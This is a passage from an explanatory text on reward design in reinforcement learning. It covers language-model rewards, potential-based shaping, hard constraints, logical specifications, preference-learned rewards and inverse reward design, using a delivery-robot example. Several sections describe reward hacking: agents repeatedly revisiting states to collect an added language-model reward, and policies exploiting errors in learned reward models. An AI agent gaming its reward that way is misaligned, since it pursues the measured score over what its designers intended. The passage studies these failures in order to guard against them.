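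Other methods ask the language model for judgements instead of code. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), the model itself provides the reward. Martin Klissarov and colleagues compared several approaches in 2025, and Müller and Kudenko describe the results in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Asking a model for a number worked poorly in complex environments. Reward code matched the task better than measuring the similarity between a state and a description of the goal, but it required a useful symbolic description of the environment. Training a reward model on a language model's comparisons worked best, although this sometimes rewarded unwanted behaviour.

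Müller and Kudenko's own method limits the harm such mistakes can do. A small vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, looks at pairs of images from the simulator and judges which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score r(s) from these judgements, and the program uses it as a potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s))

The function σ maps the score to between 0 and 1. The potential is zero where an episode ends, and reaching the goal earns 1, so the last step still gives at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Because this is potential-based shaping, wrong judgements can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. The researchers report faster learning on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen. The designer still has to provide the success reward, which remains the standard for judging the agent.

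Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to help agents that had stopped improving. The model reads a description of past runs, picks out the states where the agent's choice mattered most, and suggests better actions. It also adds a reward in those states:

reward = environment's reward + α × language model's reward

Here α sets the weight of the model's judgement. Tan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on Pong and simulated robots. However, the added reward isn't potential-based. If the agent can repeatedly return to a state where the model judges its action favourably, it may learn to do so to collect the added reward.

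### Limits instead of prices

A penalty reduces the agent's return when it behaves badly, but the agent will still do so if the gain is larger than the penalty. A *hard constraint* limits the bad behaviour itself. The agent maximises its return only over policies that keep the expected number of violations below a chosen level. For the delivery robot, the designer could allow at most one crash per 1,000 trips. This rules out full speed, which causes one crash per 100 trips, however much time it saves. The designer doesn't have to find the penalty of 500, because a common algorithm adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below it.

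Constraints can work well in practice. A four-legged robot learned successfully when it lost future reward for each violation, but it learned nothing when every constraint applied at full strength from the start. Constraints also cover only the violations the designer lists, and a robot that stands still satisfies every constraint, so the agent still needs a good reward for doing the task.

Designers can also replace the reward function with a logical specification, a formula such as "collect the parcel, then reach the destination, and never enter the stairwell". In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe specifications as more intuitive than rewards, which they consider tedious to design and prone to error. A formula can state precisely the order in which events must happen and what the agent must never do. However, if the agent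 learns only whether a finished run satisfied the formula, it faces the same exploration problem as with a reward given only for success.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

People who can't write a good reward can often say which of two runs is better. A program can train a network to predict rewards that agree with their choices. The usual method assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

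exp(G₁)/[exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns. If run 1 has a predicted return 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made become likely.

With the usual loss function, one mistaken choice can have a large influence. If the predicted return is 20 points higher for the run that the person rejected, the loss is about 20. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) propose a loss, based on their alignment score, that can't exceed 2 for any pair of runs. In theory, some wrong choices don't change which reward is best under such a loss, provided each choice is more likely right than wrong and the loss counts only which run has the higher return. In tests on Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, it did as well as the usual loss or better. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it captured people's preferred driving styles more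 distinctly.

Optimising a learned reward too far is still dangerous. Fluri, Lang and Abate showed in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. This can happen because training changes the agent's behaviour, and the new behaviour may be rare in the data. If nobody compared runs in which the delivery robot goes back and forth, the model's reward for doing so is a guess, and a large overestimate would barely affect its average error.

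Knox and colleagues add that a designer who doesn't know the true reward has no obvious way to verify a learned one, though the return comparison can still catch some faults. Because useful proxies are often hackable in theory, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests treating learned rewards as aids to learning rather than specifications to optimise. Müller and Kudenko's method does this by turning a learned score into a potential.

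### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind, but the agent may later meet others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The method infers which true rewards could have led someone to write this one for the training environment. In a new environment, the agent plans cautiously where those possible rewards differ.

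Suppose the delivery robot trained in a building with dry floors, and its reward has no term for wet ones. In a new building, it can save ten steps, worth 1 point, by crossing 2 metres of wet floor. If it followed the reward literally, it would take the shortcut. But because the training building had no wet floors, the written reward is consistent with a true penalty of 0, 1 or 50 points per metre. If the robot treats the three as equally likely, the expected penalty for crossing is 2 × 17 = 34 points, so it takes the longer route.

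Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments suggested that this approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. Booth and colleagues' study supports the assumption behind it, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones. But 17 per cent of the submitted rewards failed even in the easy layouts, and the method can give wrong results when the reward was already wrong for the situations its designer had in mind. It can also make a robot too cautious. If the new building had carpet instead of wet floors, the robot might make the same detour for no benefit.
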